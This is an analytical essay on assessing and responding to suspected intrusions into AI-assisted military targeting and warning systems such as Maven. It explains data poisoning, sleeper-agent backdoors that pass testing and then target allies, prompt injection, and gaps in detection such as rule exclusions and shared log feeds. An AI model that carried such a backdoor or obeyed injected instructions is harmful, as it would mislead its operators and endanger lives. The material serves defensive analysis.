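# How states should respond to intrusions detected in AI-assisted warning and decision systems

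## The systems, the ways they are attacked, and two kinds of alarm

Armed forces collect far more surveillance data than their analysts can look at, and they increasingly use software to do the first reading. Decision-support systems are software that turns data into assessments or recommendations for a human decision-maker. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the 1970s, when designers wrote the decision rules by hand. Newer systems learn patterns from data. They find vehicles in satellite images, summarise intercepted messages and rank the actions open to a commander. An adversary who broke into one and changed its results could mislead the people who act on those results, sometimes by using weapons.

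A state has to decide how to respond when something suggests an intrusion into one of these systems. Governments have publicly confirmed few intrusions into military AI, so much of the evidence comes from ordinary military networks, civil infrastructure, nuclear warning, and wargames. How far this evidence applies to military AI depends on how the AI systems work and where they are open to attack.

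### From sensor to decision

Palantir, a data-analytics company, builds the Maven Smart System, the US military's main platform of this kind. Pentagon officials quoted in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, say it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. They credit it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Much about the system is secret. The fullest public account of how it works is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The explainer draws on video demonstrations, published interviews and internal Palantir documents.

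Suppose a drone films a missile launcher parked beside a road. The video is one of many feeds that reach Maven. The installation at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. In a step called data fusion, Maven puts the feeds on a single map, so that the video, a radar return and an intercepted radio call from the same place appear together. A computer-vision model, trained on labelled images to recognise launchers, then finds the launcher in the video and draws a yellow box around it. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

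An analyst checks the label. If the analyst confirms it, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons, which the user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco's (2024) history of the army corps that helped to develop the system, explains that the request then goes up the chain of command for approval. Someone orders the strike or declines to. Sensors then film the result, and analysts judge the damage in the same software. A false feed could therefore corrupt both the reason for a strike and the assessment of its damage.

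Large language models, which generate text in answer to written requests, are used alongside this chain. CSIS lists tools that answer questions in plain language, process uploaded documents, and let staff build new functions without writing code. Wood and colleagues argue that people should name the specific system they mean instead of talking about "AI" in general. This advice also applies to intrusions, because vision models and language models fail in different ways, and an intrusion may compromise only one of them.

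Palantir maintains that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that this offers little reassurance, because the software has already narrowed the choice before a human sees it and its recommendations are hard to verify under time pressure. Figures in Probasco's history support their argument. Army leaders hoped for a thousand targeting decisions in an hour, and a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven had matched the performance of one with more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war. If a cell of 20 had to make all thousand decisions, each would get 72 seconds of one person's time. In that time an officer can reject a school bus that the software has marked as a target, but it would be much harder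 to catch that a real launcher belongs to an ally.

### Where an attacker can act

An adversary can attack at the sensor, changing what the camera sees without touching the software. Researchers call this input manipulation or evasion. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of stray road markings that could steer a driverless car towards oncoming traffic. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter from a National Academies study for the US Air Force, cites an experiment in which researchers made an image classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Camouflage and decoys have always worked on human observers in a similar way, but software adds a new weakness, because a change too slight for a person to notice can be enough to alter its label. An attacker who can reach the data link may also send false sensor readings directly.

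An attacker can also act earlier by poisoning the training data, which means deliberately corrupting the examples from which a model learns. Poisoning may make the model worse in general, or it may plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a visual mark. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, stresses that the attacker may never have to break into anything, because developers themselves collect material from the public web and shared datasets. Poisoning remains possible after the model enters service. According to Probasco, Maven's developers worked in 90-day cycles of changes, tests and exercises, and any retraining on fresh data gives an attacker another opportunity.

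The finished model is a file, mostly a long list of numbers, and someone can alter or swap it on its way from the developer to the command post. At least 21 companies helped build the version of Maven that Probasco studied, which suggests how many organizations may handle a system's components. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe the worst outcome as a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally in tests but under certain conditions acts against its operators' intent, for example by targeting allied forces.

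Language models have an additional weakness, called prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, and the model may follow them. This works because a chatbot receives its user's instructions and the documents it has to read as one stream of text, with no dependable way to tell them apart. Air Force Times describes a harmless demonstration in which a user asked an AI browser to analyse a file about horses and got back the words "Trust No AI", because the file contained hidden commands. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, has called the problem unsolved. Attackers have many places to hide instructions. Maven's users upload documents to it, and Vassilev, in a NIST presentation on company chatbots, shows documents, databases and the web as outside sources that feed the model. A planted document may instead contain falsehoods, which the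 model then repeats in a fluent summary.

The administrative layer configures everything else. It holds the accounts and permissions, the choice of feeds, the rules for when a notification appears, and the functions that staff have built. Maven restricts data and tailors each person's screen according to role and clearance. Somebody with administrator rights could remove a feed or hide a category of detections without knowing any machine learning. Research papers focus on attacks specific to machine learning, but the National Academies judged in 2023 that traditional attacks, through software flaws, insiders and stolen privileges, frequently outweigh them. That still seems right, because an intruder who can change the settings doesn't need to fool the model.

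### The 250-document experiments

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a language model's training text to poison it, which would be impractical for a large model. In this joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document began as ordinary prose and turned to gibberish after a trigger phrase. Including repeat runs and runs with different amounts of clean text, the team trained 72 models.

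If the backdoor worked, a model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense. The team measured this by perplexity, a score for how improbable text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this did not protect it, even though the 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the text, as earlier work assumed, the same model would have required roughly 155,000 documents of that length.

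This result establishes less about military systems than some summaries claim. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, says 250 documents are enough to poison a language model "of any size", but the experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters. Gibberish is also a crude behaviour and easy to spot. Making a model quietly misread one kind of report might take many more examples, and Souly and colleagues leave that question open. They also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered and their percentage hardly did for two other behaviours, switching from English to German and complying with harmful requests.

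A larger gap is that the team did not test whether a backdoor planted during the main training survives a realistic version of the further training that developers use to make commercial models useful and safe. In one of their smaller experiments, extra training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also did not demonstrate a complete attack, and because they worked only with language models, the figure of 250 does not carry over to the image classifier that draws Maven's boxes. The trend matters more than that figure, because it means defenders can no longer count on the volume of training data to dilute the poison, at least within the range tested.

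### Secrecy, integrity and availability

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy of these attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts them partly by the property the attacker wants to violate. A system loses secrecy when an outsider reads or copies what it holds, such as its training data, the model itself or a list of targets. It loses availability when its users cannot get results from it. It loses integrity when somebody alters its data, model or outputs without authorisation.

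Users notice lost availability quickly because the map stops updating or the screen goes blank. Theft can go unnoticed for a long time, but it leaves the outputs correct, and monitoring may catch the copied data as it leaves the network. Lost integrity is the hardest to notice because the map still refreshes, boxes still appear, and the rankings seem sensible. Most of the outputs may even be correct, since an attacker who wants to stay hidden has reason to change as little as possible.

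A compromised model can look normal in testing. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model, during fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. On standard tests, the model performed much like a version without the backdoor, and it behaved properly even when a prompt contained a phrase resembling the trigger. To find the backdoor, a tester would have had to guess the exact trigger. The National Academies regard testing against every possible trigger as intractable, which is also why it is so hard to prove, after a repair, that a backdoor is gone. They recommend monitoring the running system for a decline in performance. This makes sense against an attack that degrades results across the board, but a backdoor causes no decline to measure until its trigger appears.

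Ordinary mistakes also help hide an attack, because a few errors caused by an attacker will be hard to pick out in any classifier that errs regularly. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, an account based on Bloomberg's reporting, said Maven made correct identifications about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The figure is old, and the software has changed a great deal since.

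### Intrusion, tampering and fault

An intrusion is unauthorised access to a system, whether or not anything in it changes. Tampering is the deliberate alteration of a system's data, model, software or settings. The two often occur together, but a spy who only reads files has intruded without tampering, and someone who puts poisoned documents on the public web may tamper with a future model without intruding. An enemy who puts out a painted decoy has done neither, so security software that detects break-ins will register nothing, however badly the decoy misleads the classifier.

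A fault is an unintended failure, and it may look like tampering. Soldiers Probasco interviewed had noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed, and the developers improved it. The National Academies also list dirt on sensors, slow changes in a landscape, and updates to a sensor's software as causes of gradual decline. An operator who sees only that the boxes have become less accurate cannot tell whether the cause is one of these or an attack.

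The National Academies use one term, "AI corruption", to cover both deliberate and accidental causes. This is reasonable for engineers who test equipment, because a wrong output does the same damage whatever produced it. It is less useful to a government, because a fault only needs to be repaired, while tampering means there is an adversary. The adversary may have altered other things and may be watching how the defender reacts, and the state may want to act against it.

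### Intrusion alarms and threat warnings

An intrusion alarm is a sign that somebody has entered or altered the AI system itself. It might be a login from an unfamiliar place, a model file that no longer matches the approved copy, or an unexplained drop in accuracy. A threat warning is the AI system's report of something in the outside world, such as an approaching missile or the launcher beside the road. People mix the two up in everyday speech, but doing so in a crisis could be dangerous, above all in nuclear warning. A commander who receives a threat warning has to ask whether the enemy is attacking, while the people who maintain the system have to respond to an intrusion alarm by asking whether its outputs can still be trusted.

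The answer to the maintainers' question affects the answer to the commander's. Suppose Maven marks the launcher, and ten minutes later a technician discovers that someone replaced the vision model overnight without authority. The discovery weakens the evidence for the launcher, but doesn't show that the launcher is imaginary. How much it weakens the evidence depends on what the replacement does and on whether anything outside Maven, such as a patrol with binoculars, confirms the sighting. It also weakens the evidence that the unmarked parts of the map are clear, because tampering that can invent a launcher can equally well conceal one. A commander who discounts every threat warning after an intrusion alarm, but still trusts the quiet sectors, has not allowed for concealed threats. The intrusion alarm may also be false, because an authorised update that nobody logged would look much the same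 to the technician.

A state that receives an intrusion alarm has three broad options for the system. Continuing means keeping it in normal use during the investigation. Degraded operation means keeping only part of it in use, or giving its outputs less weight or authority. Halting means taking it out of use until the people responsible judge it trustworthy.

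## What an intrusion alarm shows

Whether to keep using the system, degrade it or halt it depends partly on how likely it is that someone has entered or altered it. An alarm alone seldom settles this. Alarms can come from several places, and some kinds are much more informative than others.

### What can raise the alarm

Most of the alarms that researchers have studied come from network detectors, which are programs that watch traffic and log files for signs of attack. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes two designs. A signature detector compares activity with a stored list of known attack patterns, so it recognises familiar attacks quickly but has difficulty with new ones. An anomaly detector learns what is usual for each user or machine and flags whatever is unusual. It may catch a new attack, but it may also flag an officer who logs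 in at three in the morning because a war has started. A crisis changes many people's habits at once, so anomaly detectors will probably give more false alarms when commanders most need to avoid them. Neither design can establish whether a classifier labels aircraft differently after an intrusion.

A file-integrity check covers less but is more conclusive. Software computes a short fingerprint of the model file and compares it with the fingerprint of the approved copy. If the two differ, the file has almost certainly changed. The check can't show who changed it or whether the change matters.

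Odd outputs are weaker evidence of an intrusion, because ordinary faults produce them too, but they do concern what the commander relies on. The same is true of a disagreement with another sensor. If the vision model marks a launcher and the radar shows an empty road, the operator cannot tell which is wrong, and the cause may be a decoy instead of an intrusion.

An intelligence tip, such as an intercepted boast that the enemy can read a targeting feed, may be the only sign that points to a hostile actor from the start. But tips are often vague about which system or version is affected, and the source may be mistaken or lying. By contrast, a technician who finds an unknown administrator account during maintenance has solid evidence that something is wrong, but the account may be months old, and it doesn't show who owned it or what they did.

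### From an alarm to a probability

How far an alarm should change anyone's mind depends on the base rate, which is how probable an intrusion was before the alarm sounded, and on how often the detector sounds with and without an intrusion. Bayes' rule combines these numbers:

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

Here I stands for an intrusion, A for an alarm, and the vertical bar for "given". P(A | I) is the detection rate and P(A | not I) is the false-alarm rate. In words, the probability that an alarm is true equals the probability that an intrusion occurs and triggers an alarm, divided by the probability of any alarm.

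People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge such cases by intuition. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

He then applied the rule to a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users and 1,000,000 log records a day. He grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each and assumed that two of those events were intrusions. A detector that catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one innocent event in 100,000 will give about one false alarm and two true ones a day, so about 66% of its alarms will be true. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, that share falls to 58%. If it catches every intrusion but wrongly flags one innocent event in 1,000, it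 will give about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms will be true. The false-alarm rate therefore matters far more than the detection rate when intrusions are rare.

Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests of real detectors. Several had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. He estimated that at those rates, between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would be true. The best signature detectors came close to meeting the requirement, but their detection rates fell sharply when testers used attacks that were new to the detectors.

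He acknowledged that his frequencies were assumptions, and he treated all intrusions as one kind of event. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact figures. A closely guarded military system might see far fewer than two intrusions a day, which would make the problem worse.

### False alarms in working security centres

Organisations usually send their alarms to a security operations centre, a team that decides which ones to follow up. The most detailed measurements from such a centre are in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues. They examined 115 million network alerts from an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022 and could link only 0.01% of them to successful attacks. The centre's nine security staff faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day.

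Many of the other 99.99% of alerts were correct detections. At least 27% of the alerts came from real attacks that failed. Another 49% were what analysts call benign triggers, where the detector correctly flagged something the organisation had a legitimate reason for, such as running an outdated program that an old system still needs. The centre runs an unusually open network for scientists around the world, and Yang and colleagues warn against generalising from it.

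Other counts vary widely. Moran (2026), in *Risk-Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models*, repeats a widely quoted figure of 10,000 or more alerts a day, over half of them false, but takes it from earlier surveys. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organisation at roughly 100 a day and the largest at nearly 1,000, and notes that no standard benchmark exists. Part of the difference probably depends on whether alerts are counted before or after filtering. At the centre described in *SherAgent* (2026), automatic filtering reduced thousands of raw alerts a day to hundreds. No single false-alarm rate from this literature can simply be applied to a military system. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, reviewed 87 core studies of alert screening and found that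 only a small share had tested their methods in working centres. They still regard the low base rate as a main reason analysts are overwhelmed.

There is less evidence about alarms on AI systems. *ADR* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) describes a detector that Uber runs on its AI agents, which are language models that write code and operate other software for employees. Analysts judged 34% of the alerts that reached them to be true and 49% false. The remaining 17% were accurate but harmless, and most of these were triggered by the company's own security testers.

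In a laboratory test, the same detector gave no false alarms in 260 harmless tasks. Li and colleagues did not design those tasks to match the mix of real work, and they point out that many of the false alerts at Uber were cautious referrals of complicated sessions. Zero in 260 is also compatible with a true rate of about 1%, which would mean around 100 false alarms a day across Uber's 10,000 daily sessions. A vendor's clean test record therefore does little to show how a detector will behave in service.

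Military tests show that staff may also miss or ignore signs of an intrusion. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) that testers playing an adversary took control of weapon systems with relative ease and mostly escaped notice. In one test the detectors identified the testers' activity, but administrators ignored the warnings because they were always "red", according to Lawfare's *Summary*. In another, testers deliberately crashed a system, and its users suspected nothing because it often crashed anyway. These tests are eight years old and concern weapons, not decision-support software. Still, they include a true alarm that failed for the reason Axelsson predicted in 2000, that staff would learn to ignore all alarms if only a low proportion were true.

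Laboratory experiments suggest that frequent false alarms impair people's judgment as well as boring them. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes a study in which one group trained on alarms of which 52% were true, and another on alarms of which 12% were true. Both groups then judged a set in which 32% were true. The group trained on mostly false alarms missed more real threats and accepted more false alarms.

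### A worked example

Suppose an air-defence classifier labels aircraft as friendly or hostile, and has a 1% chance of being compromised in a crisis week. "Compromised" means that an intruder has altered it in a way that changes labels commanders depend on. A detector sounds in 90% of weeks when the classifier is compromised and in 5% of weeks when it is clean. After an alarm, staff run a second, independent check that catches 80% of compromises and has a 10% false-alarm rate.

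The arithmetic is easier to follow with 10,000 such weeks.

| | All weeks | Detector sounds | Second check also positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier compromised | 100 | 90 | 72 |
| Classifier clean | 9,900 | 495 | about 50 |
| Share of weeks compromised | 1% | about 15% | about 59% |

The detector catches 90 of the 100 compromises but also sounds in 495 clean weeks, so an alarm raises the probability of a compromise from 1% to about 15%. The second check removes most of the false alarms and keeps most of the true ones, which raises the probability to about 59% for the alarms that remain.

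The calculation is quicker with odds. Multiplying the initial odds of a compromise, here 1 to 99, by the alarm's likelihood ratio gives the updated odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the alarm is in a compromised week than in a clean one. It is 18 for the detector (90% against 5%) and 8 for a positive result on the second check (80% against 10%). The ratio measures how strong a piece of evidence is, whatever the base rate.

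The 1% is the least certain number in the example, because nobody has a record of crisis weeks from which to calculate it. The same problem arises in judging defences against fraud, and *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting results across a plausible range of base rates. If the chance of compromise were 0.1%, the first alarm would raise it to about 2% and the second to 13%. If it were 5%, perhaps because intelligence had warned of an attack on this system, the figures would be 49% and 88%. An honest report to a commander would give the range as well as the central figure.

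The 5% false-alarm rate is also optimistic. A detector that examined as many events as Axelsson's small installation would see 700,000 in a week. To raise a false alarm in only one out of 20 weeks without an intrusion, it could wrongly flag no more than about one event in 14 million, which is 140 times stricter than the standard he feared might be unattainable. So the alarm in this example must have passed through some filtering, by software or by people, before it reaches whoever commands the air defences.

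At 15%, the alarm is still probably false, but the commander should not ignore it, because the risk is fifteen times what it was before. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* makes the general point that acting on every signal is expensive, while ignoring signals makes a detector useless. Whether to act at 15% depends on how much harm each response would do if it proved wrong.

The second check is often a person, and people also make mistakes. According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that investigate security incidents, experienced human analysts recognise 85–90% of real attacks and correctly dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. If an analyst with those error rates confirmed the first alarm, the probability would rise from 15% to between 34% and 45%, well short of 59%. Analysts who know the particular system may do better. *A Controlled Experiment* cites research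 in which familiarity with a specific network helped people judge alarms more than general expertise did.

### When a second check adds little

The increase from 15% to 59% is valid only if the two checks are independent. In a clean week, a false alarm from the detector must not make a false alarm from the second check more likely, and the same must hold for missed intrusions in a compromised week.

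A shared data feed can break this condition. Suppose both checks read the same log server, and half of the detector's false alarms come from corrupted logs that also set off the second check. In the other half, the second check still gives a false positive only 10% of the time. It would then wrongly confirm about 272 of the 495 false alarms, instead of 50. It would still confirm 72 real compromises, but the probability of a compromise after two positive results would be only about 21%. If the second check always repeated the first, the probability would stay at 15%.

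Two checks can also share a cause without sharing any data. Suppose a contractor installs a legitimate update overnight and forgets to log it. The anomaly detector sounds because of the unusual traffic, and the file-integrity check fails because the model file has changed. One harmless event caused both alarms, but a duty officer could easily take them as strong confirmation of an intrusion. Before multiplying the ratios, the staff should look for a harmless event that could have set off both alarms.

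Dependence also causes missed attacks. An intruder who controls the log server can suppress alarms from every check that reads from it. Uber's detector illustrates a milder problem. One language model screens sessions quickly and another investigates more slowly, but both read the same record of the agent's session. The detector caught 28 of 42 attacks (67%) in the laboratory test. When Li and colleagues removed the quick tier and sent everything to the slower one, detection rose to about 80%, because the first tier had been closing cases that the second would have recognised. The change also produced two false alarms.

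Combining weak signals can still be very effective. Roelofs et al. (2024) did this with alert data from a company with over 50,000 employees, and their model found all 592 known attacks with only two false positives. Such results cover only attacks that somebody eventually noticed, and a large company provides far more examples to learn from than an air-defence classifier will ever have.

A better second check for that classifier would be independent of the suspect network. Staff could run recordings of already identified aircraft through an offline copy of the approved model and compare its labels with the live system's. Corrupted network logs would not affect the comparison. An unlogged update still could, but staff would at least see how it had changed the labels.

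### What a clean result leaves open

Bayes' rule also applies when no alarm sounds. In the worked example, a week without an alarm lowers the probability of compromise from 1% to about 0.1%. If the alarm sounds but the second check finds no compromise, the probability falls from 15% to about 4%.

Both figures assume that the check could have detected the tampering. If the attacker planted a backdoor before the air force approved the model, the approved copy contains the backdoor too, and the file-integrity check will find that the files match. The check gives the same result whether or not this tampering is present, so its likelihood ratio is one and a clean result does not change the 15%.

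Detection rates don't reveal this problem because they average only over the attacks that somebody thought to test. If the detector's 90% rate applies only to network break-ins, and half of the 1% risk comes from poisoned data or other tampering that it cannot detect, a week without an alarm lowers the risk from 1% to just under 0.6%, not to 0.1%.

Blind spots also grow over time, partly because analysts try to reduce false alarms. When a detection rule triggers too often, they add an exclusion, which makes the rule ignore a particular program or account. Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced this through nine years of changes to a large public collection of detection rules. Maintainers had added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrawn them 304 times, and the researchers estimate that 87% of exclusions remain in force three years after they are added. Each exclusion may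 have been sensible when it was written, but an attacker without special privileges could exploit 64% of the exclusions based on a file's name or location by choosing the right filename.

Some intrusions never set off a network alarm. Yang and colleagues found that the supercomputing centre's network alerts could not have detected 4 of the 11 successful attacks they studied. In another case, an attacker entered a misconfigured database server and downloaded files to it within two minutes. All but one of the roughly 1,100 related alerts came later, from the server scanning other machines and trying to log in to them. An intruder who wanted only to change a classifier's settings would have no reason to do things that set off so many alerts.

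Inspecting the model itself is the obvious remedy, and the US intelligence community spent several years trying to make it work. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. Weight analysis checks the model's internal numbers for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, when clean ones are available for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It did better on larger models but takes a lot of computing.

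Methods that succeeded with images often failed with text, and Reese and colleagues think the established techniques require too much computation to use on today's large language models. An inspection that finds nothing might therefore be useful evidence about a small model that classifies aircraft, but nearly worthless for a chatbot that summarises intelligence reports.

### Four questions inside one alarm

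People who ask whether an alarm is genuine may be asking whether anybody gained access, whether anything changed, whether the change affects outputs that matter, or whether there was hostile intent. The answers to these four questions can differ, and each possible response to the alarm depends on only some of them.

Many alarms show only that someone gained access or tried to. A firewall may record thousands of failed attempts to guess a password, none of which gives anyone a reason to distrust the classifier. Yet detectors often mix failed attempts with successful ones, and *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules which do not separate them create significantly more work for analysts. If someone did get in, the defenders should change passwords, close the route and assume that the intruder has read whatever was within reach, even if the intruder altered nothing. Halting the classifier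 would not protect information that has already been stolen, such as a target list.

An intruder's access to a system doesn't prove tampering, though it can make tampering easy. The Intercept's *An Entire Generation of American Weapons Is Wide Open to Hackers* (2018) reports that in one of the American weapons tests, the testers could see the operators' screens in real time and manipulate the system. The possibility of tampering is enough reason to compare every model file and setting with an approved record and restore any that don't match.

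The choice between continuing, operating in a degraded mode and halting depends mostly on whether a change affects outputs that matter. If an altered feed covers a region where no forces operate, a repair may be enough. If the classifier has begun to label friendly aircraft as hostile, its users should stop relying on those labels at once, whether the cause is an enemy or a botched update. Staff can test for such effects with recordings of known aircraft, but a backdoor may stay dormant during the test, so they may be able to report only that they found no effect.

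Hostile intent is the hardest of the four to infer from technical evidence. The harmless alerts at Uber came from people who really were probing its systems, but with the company's permission. A hidden trigger inside a model can also arise without an attack. Reese and colleagues found that models develop "natural trojans" when they learn false shortcuts from training data, such as associating cows with grass, and that an attacker may be able to exploit these much like planted ones. Evidence of hostility gives defenders a reason to search for further tampering and to consider whether the adversary staged the alarm to get the system switched off. A state also needs such evidence before it acts against a suspected intruder, and it must still work out who was responsible.

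The 15% and 59% in the worked example are the probabilities that an intruder did all three things: got in, altered the classifier and changed labels that matter. The probability that someone merely gained access is at least as high, and may be much higher. If a report gives only one percentage for "a genuine alarm", the commander can't distinguish the two and may halt a system on evidence that only justifies changing the passwords.

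Some of these questions also take longer to answer than others. At the supercomputing centre, investigations after an attack took 53 days on average, far longer than a week-long crisis. A technician who finds that someone replaced the vision model overnight knows immediately that something changed, and may learn within hours whether the new model mislabels known aircraft. Finding out who replaced it and why may take weeks, but the staff don't need to know that to stop trusting its labels.

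## Continuing to operate during an investigation

When a state continues to operate a system during an investigation, users see the same screens and give the outputs the same weight in decisions as before. If a headquarters tells its commanders to trust the outputs less, it has already moved to degraded operation.

While a system stays in normal use during an investigation, the security staff monitor it more closely, for instance by recording more of its activity and comparing its live labels with those of an offline copy. They copy the logs, the settings and the model file before anyone attempts a repair, because a repair may erase traces of what the intruder did. A named person also has to decide again at a fixed time whether normal use should go on. These steps distinguish continuing from ignoring the alarm, which can look the same from the outside. The administrators who ignored the always-red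 warnings in the American weapons test also kept their system in normal use.

An order to continue operating should last until the first test that could change the decision, rather than until the investigation ends. If the investigation took 53 days, the average at the supercomputing centre, a commander who agreed to continue "until we know" would be agreeing to nearly two months. For the air-defence classifier, the first such test might use recordings of known aircraft, which staff could finish within hours. The order can also list findings that would end normal use immediately, such as friendly aircraft labelled as hostile.

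### The case for continuing

The argument has four premises:

1. The mission needs what the system does.
2. An intruder can have access without having altered any outputs.
3. A visible reaction tells the intruder that the defenders know.
4. Forces should expect to fight on networks that an enemy has entered.

If all four hold, a state should normally keep the system in use until it finds evidence of tampering that matters.

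The need to keep a system running during an investigation can be very strong. DefenseScoop's *Air Force deploys cloud-based C2 capability to all NORAD air defense sectors* (2024) describes Cloud-Based Command and Control (CBC2), software used in every air defence sector of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches North American airspace. The Air Force introduced CBC2 to replace older systems, and it combines hundreds of radar and other data feeds in one display. Without it, air battle managers had to consult different screens for different sensors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. They still have to watch the sky during an investigation, and the longer they use the combined display, the less practice they will get with separate screens.

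A force may need the function a suspect system performs without needing that particular system. If an older system or a clean second copy can do the job, there is little operational reason to keep the suspect one running. The more a commander relies on a system's picture of events, the more harmful it can be to lose that picture or be misled by it.

An intruder who has gained access to a system may not have altered its outputs. NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, a guide for engineers, lists what a well-resourced intruder may want: to steal information, to undermine a mission, or to get into position to do either later. An intruder who wants to steal information has good reason to leave the outputs alone, because users will keep entering new secrets as long as the system works. In that case, halting the system would stop the theft but would not make the outputs more accurate, since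 the intruder had not changed them.

An intruder who waits before tampering with the system poses a harder problem, because tests find nothing while the outputs are still correct. The tampering begins on a day that suits the enemy, perhaps the first day of a war, so correct outputs in peacetime are weak evidence that the system will be reliable in the crisis it was built for. A state that keeps using the system during a quiet period should use that time to find and remove the intruder, because it will have much less reason to trust the outputs once fighting starts.

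### Watching an intruder who doesn't know it

If the defenders shut a system down or change every password at once, the intruder learns that they have detected the intrusion. The intruder may then delete evidence, switch to a second way in that nobody has found, or do whatever damage is still possible. An intruder who feels safe may reveal what he or she is looking for and which other machines are compromised.

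In the classic example, which is civilian, an intruder entered computers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California in August 1986. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who helped to run the computers, described in *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (1988) how the staff let the intruder stay and recorded the sessions on separate equipment that the intruder couldn't see. Over the following months the intruder tried to get into about 450 computers, many of them military, and succeeded with more than 30. The staff eventually planted invented documents about missile defence, which kept the intruder connected long enough to help investigators trace the calls to West Germany.

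The defenders of a military AI system may not have these advantages. An intruder with administrator rights might be able to read the defenders' messages and see what they record, so they would need separate computers and telephones. The laboratory's machines were also not being used to choose targets, yet the intruder went on attacking other organisations while the staff watched. NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012), which the institute replaced in 2025, called delayed containment dangerous for this reason. It advised defenders to watch an attacker only inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where the attacker can do no harm.

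As a compromise, the defenders of a targeting aid could use a sandbox, leaving the intruder with a working copy while quietly giving commanders the results of a clean one. NIST's later guide includes this kind of deception among its techniques. For commanders, the arrangement amounts to a concealed halt, because they are no longer using the suspect system. The deception is also hard to keep up, because an enemy who deletes a launcher from the picture and then sees aircraft attack it will work out what has happened.

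The value of secretly watching an intruder depends on what the intruder can do in the meantime. A few weeks of watching may be worth the loss if the intruder can only read files of modest value. But if the intruder can change labels that commanders act on, the defenders are risking lives every day to gather intelligence.

An enemy may also want the defenders to shut the system down. If a state halts its system after every alarm, an enemy who cannot tamper with the system can still force a shutdown by setting off the detector. Continuing to operate removes that option, which is a reason to do so even when secrecy has no value.

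### Fighting on penetrated networks

*Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) says bluntly that forces should expect intruders. It was written by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense. "The adversary is in our networks," the task force wrote, citing an infected flash drive that had compromised classified military networks in 2008. Recovery took months. The report sorts attackers into six tiers by skill and resources. States in the top two could spend billions of dollars and several years creating weaknesses in otherwise well-protected systems, and the task force concluded that nobody could defend with confidence against the most sophisticated attacks.

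If intruders are usually present, a rule to halt whenever one is found could leave a force without computers for much of a war. The task force instead wanted resilience, which it defined as the ability to keep operating acceptably despite accidental or deliberate disruption.

The study's evidence suggests that American forces could not operate with intruders in their networks. In exercises, small teams playing the enemy attacked military networks using tools that anyone could download. They typically caused so much disruption that the organisers had to restart the exercise without the intrusion. So the study supports the claim that forces will have to operate with intruders present, but it gives no reason to assume that they can. The exercises took place more than a decade ago, and in 2011 the Pentagon ordered that future ones include realistic cyber attacks, so performance may have improved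 since.

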